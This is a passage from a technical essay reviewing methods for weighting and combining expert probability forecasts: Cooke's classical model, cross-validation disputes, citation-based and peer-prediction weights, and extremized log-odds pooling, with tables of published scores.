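Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, every expert states a median and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. Two scores determine the expert's weight.

The first score, statistical accuracy, is a p-value. It measures how easily chance could explain the expert's misses if the stated ranges were right. About one true value in ten should fall outside those ranges. If seven out of ten do, the probability of at least that many misses by chance is about 1 in 110,000. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that all the weights sum to one. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen level get no weight. The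 group forecast is a linear pool of the experts' distributions.

The weights can be extremely unequal because p-values often differ by several orders of magnitude. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in 12 of them one version of the weighted pool coincided with the best expert.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights on 80 per cent of each panel's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this one-sided would happen about twice in ten million tries.

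Performance weights scored higher because their distributions were narrower. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both are acceptable, since a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Performance weights are therefore better only if the extra precision is worth a small loss of accuracy. Rongen, Nane and colleagues compared five measures of accuracy on the same 49 panels in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025). They found that performance weights did better on four, and they criticise the fifth for overlooking important biases.

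These comparisons test the source of the weights, but Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also tested the formula for combining experts' judgments into a single best estimate. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, whether the weights were equal or based on performance.

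Across all panels, the average of the medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling the distributions before taking the median, and unequal weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent. The same questions appear to have been used both to set the weights and to test them, which favours unequal weights.

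The beef example also shows how a few very high guesses can distort an average. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that very large errors are so common in expert estimates that averaging more estimates may not bring the result closer to a stable value. Probabilities are less vulnerable to this because they cannot go above 1.

### The dispute over out-of-sample tests

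Researchers seldom learn the true answers to the questions a panel was set up to answer, so they have to test performance weights on seed questions, whose answers they know. Testing on the same seed questions used to set the weights gives performance weights an unfair advantage. In tests of this kind, they beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels.

Clemen was the first to ask how well performance weights predict new answers. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat the simple average in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant advantage across 40.

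Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, and that one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Weights based on how well each expert predicted the record are equal, so the pool gives tails 0.5. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, and the pool then gives the missing tail only 0.32. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pool's probability for heads to 0.32, so the pool does badly on every toss it has to predict.

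The example assumes a perfectly balanced record, so it is less decisive than it looks. If the tosses are independent, the missing toss is unrelated to the others. A score that adds up results toss by toss then fairly measures, on average over all possible records, how well weights based on one toss fewer predict a new toss. The objection is stronger for Cooke's statistical accuracy, which is calculated from all the answers together.

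Holding out 20 per cent of the questions leaves only two for each test in a panel with ten seed questions, although averaging over all 45 possible pairs helps. The weights can also depend heavily on which questions are held out. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across the splits. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi accept that these tests support the method in general, but not the weights of any particular panel.

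They therefore also tested whether experts really differ in skill. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting differences between experts. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels. From the size of the effect, they estimate that experts do not differ in skill in about a fifth of panels.

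Their conclusion that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights does not follow from the shuffling, which shows only that the forecasters differ in skill. In the calculation with error sizes of 1 and 1.1, one forecaster is better, yet the simple average beats weights estimated from 20 questions. Only tests on new questions can show whether performance weights capture the differences in skill.

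### Weights from citations

Test questions take time to prepare, so a cheaper way of finding good experts would be useful. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, tried weighting experts by their standing among their peers. They used seven panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. An expert's weight was proportional to the number of papers by other panel members that cited the expert's work, with self-citations excluded. The table gives the combined scores, where higher is better:

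| Panel | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.169 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.199 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| Dry deposition | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.118 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.382 |

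Citation weights beat equal weights in five of the seven panels by these scores, although the paper's text reports four. One of the five is the soil panel, where every method failed. At least five wins in seven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. Performance weights did best in every panel, but they had an advantage because they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

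Weighting experts by reputation can make a pool less accurate. In the early health panel, the most cited experts tended to be the less accurate ones, and citation weights reduced the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.092 to 0.002. Citation weights are monotonic in one sense, since every new citation from a colleague raises an expert's weight, but this does not help if the citations go to the less accurate experts.

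This is the closest of these field tests to weights based on mutual trust, but it does not test consensus iteration. It counted every citation equally, whereas consensus iteration gives more influence to trust from forecasters with more consensus weight. An organiser could build a trust matrix T from a table of who cites whom and solve w = wT for the consensus weights. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang leave using such pairwise information to future work.

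### Weights from peers' forecasts

A group can also estimate forecasters' skill from the forecasts themselves, before anyone knows the outcomes. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) do this in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* by giving each forecaster a "peer assessment score". Some of the five scores they tested count only agreement beyond what chance would produce, because people can agree without knowing anything about the events. For example, two people who call every event unlikely always agree, but these scores would give them zero.

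Another version scores each forecast against a stand-in for the outcome. The stand-in is a random yes or no, with the average of the other forecasts as the probability of yes. It will sometimes be wrong, so the score needs a correction. If it is wrong with probability e, whether or not the event happens, the corrected score is

((1 − e) × score against the stand-in − e × score against its opposite) / (1 − 2e).

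Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, here twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If e is 0.2 and someone forecasts 0.9, the corrected score is −0.51 when the stand-in is yes and 2.15 when it is no. If the event happens, the stand-in is yes 80 per cent of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.02, equal to the forecast's true Brier score.

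Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates from patterns across many questions. The estimate is reliable only if the questions are alike and the forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is given. Their method would not detect a mistake that everyone shares. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, likewise finds that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs. But Cooke compares whole panels, while peer scores compare the members of one group.

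For each question, the method then averages the forecasts of the highest-scoring people who answered it, taking ten people or a tenth of all participants, whichever is more. Everyone else gets a weight of zero.

### Averaging log-odds in tournaments

Wang and colleagues also tried an alternative to the simple average that takes the mean of the forecasters' log-odds, doubles it and converts the result back into a probability. In the running example, doubling raises the equally weighted log-odds pool from 0.642 to 0.763. Satopää and colleagues proposed this kind of extremizing in 2014, and it beat several widely used pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

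Because Wang and colleagues tried both formulas with and without peer scores, their results separate the effect of the weights from that of the formula. They used 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events, three from a later contest called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from MIT. In the MIT studies, people answered questions on subjects such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. Averaging the published Brier scores within each group gives the following, with the stand-in method as the peer score:

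| | Good Judgment | Hybrid Forecasting | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of everyone | 0.161 | 0.180 | 0.410 |
| Extremized log-odds of everyone | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.526 |
| Simple average of high scorers | 0.088 | 0.158 | 0.332 |
| Extremized log-odds of high scorers | 0.068 | 0.146 | 0.413 |

In the Good Judgment data, changing either the weights or the formula alone cut the error by nearly half, and changing both cut it slightly more. This suggests the two changes partly correct the same underconfidence. The simple average of high scorers beat the simple average of everyone on 12 of the 14 datasets, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Most of the improvement in the MIT column comes from two datasets, where the error fell from about 0.35 to 0.12. The gains were smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting data, where each person had answered fewer questions and the scores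 were less reliable.

Extremizing did better than the simple average on all seven contest datasets and worse on all seven from MIT. This may be because the majority was right more often in the contests. If everyone says 0.7, doubling the log-odds gives 0.845, which improves the expected Brier score only if the event happens more than 77 per cent of the time. The majority was right on 86 to 96 per cent of questions in the contest datasets, but on only 58 to 76 per cent in the MIT datasets. The contest results use each person's last forecast before the question closed, when more information was available, though the first forecasts gave similar results.

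The two formulas have the same formal properties in both settings, so nobody could have predicted from those properties which formula would forecast better. Giving up unanimity made forecasts more accurate where crowds were usually right, but less accurate where they were often wrong. An organiser with records of past outcomes can check which case applies, but a group facing a one-off question has to judge whether its members' shared opinion deserves more confidence than they have given it.
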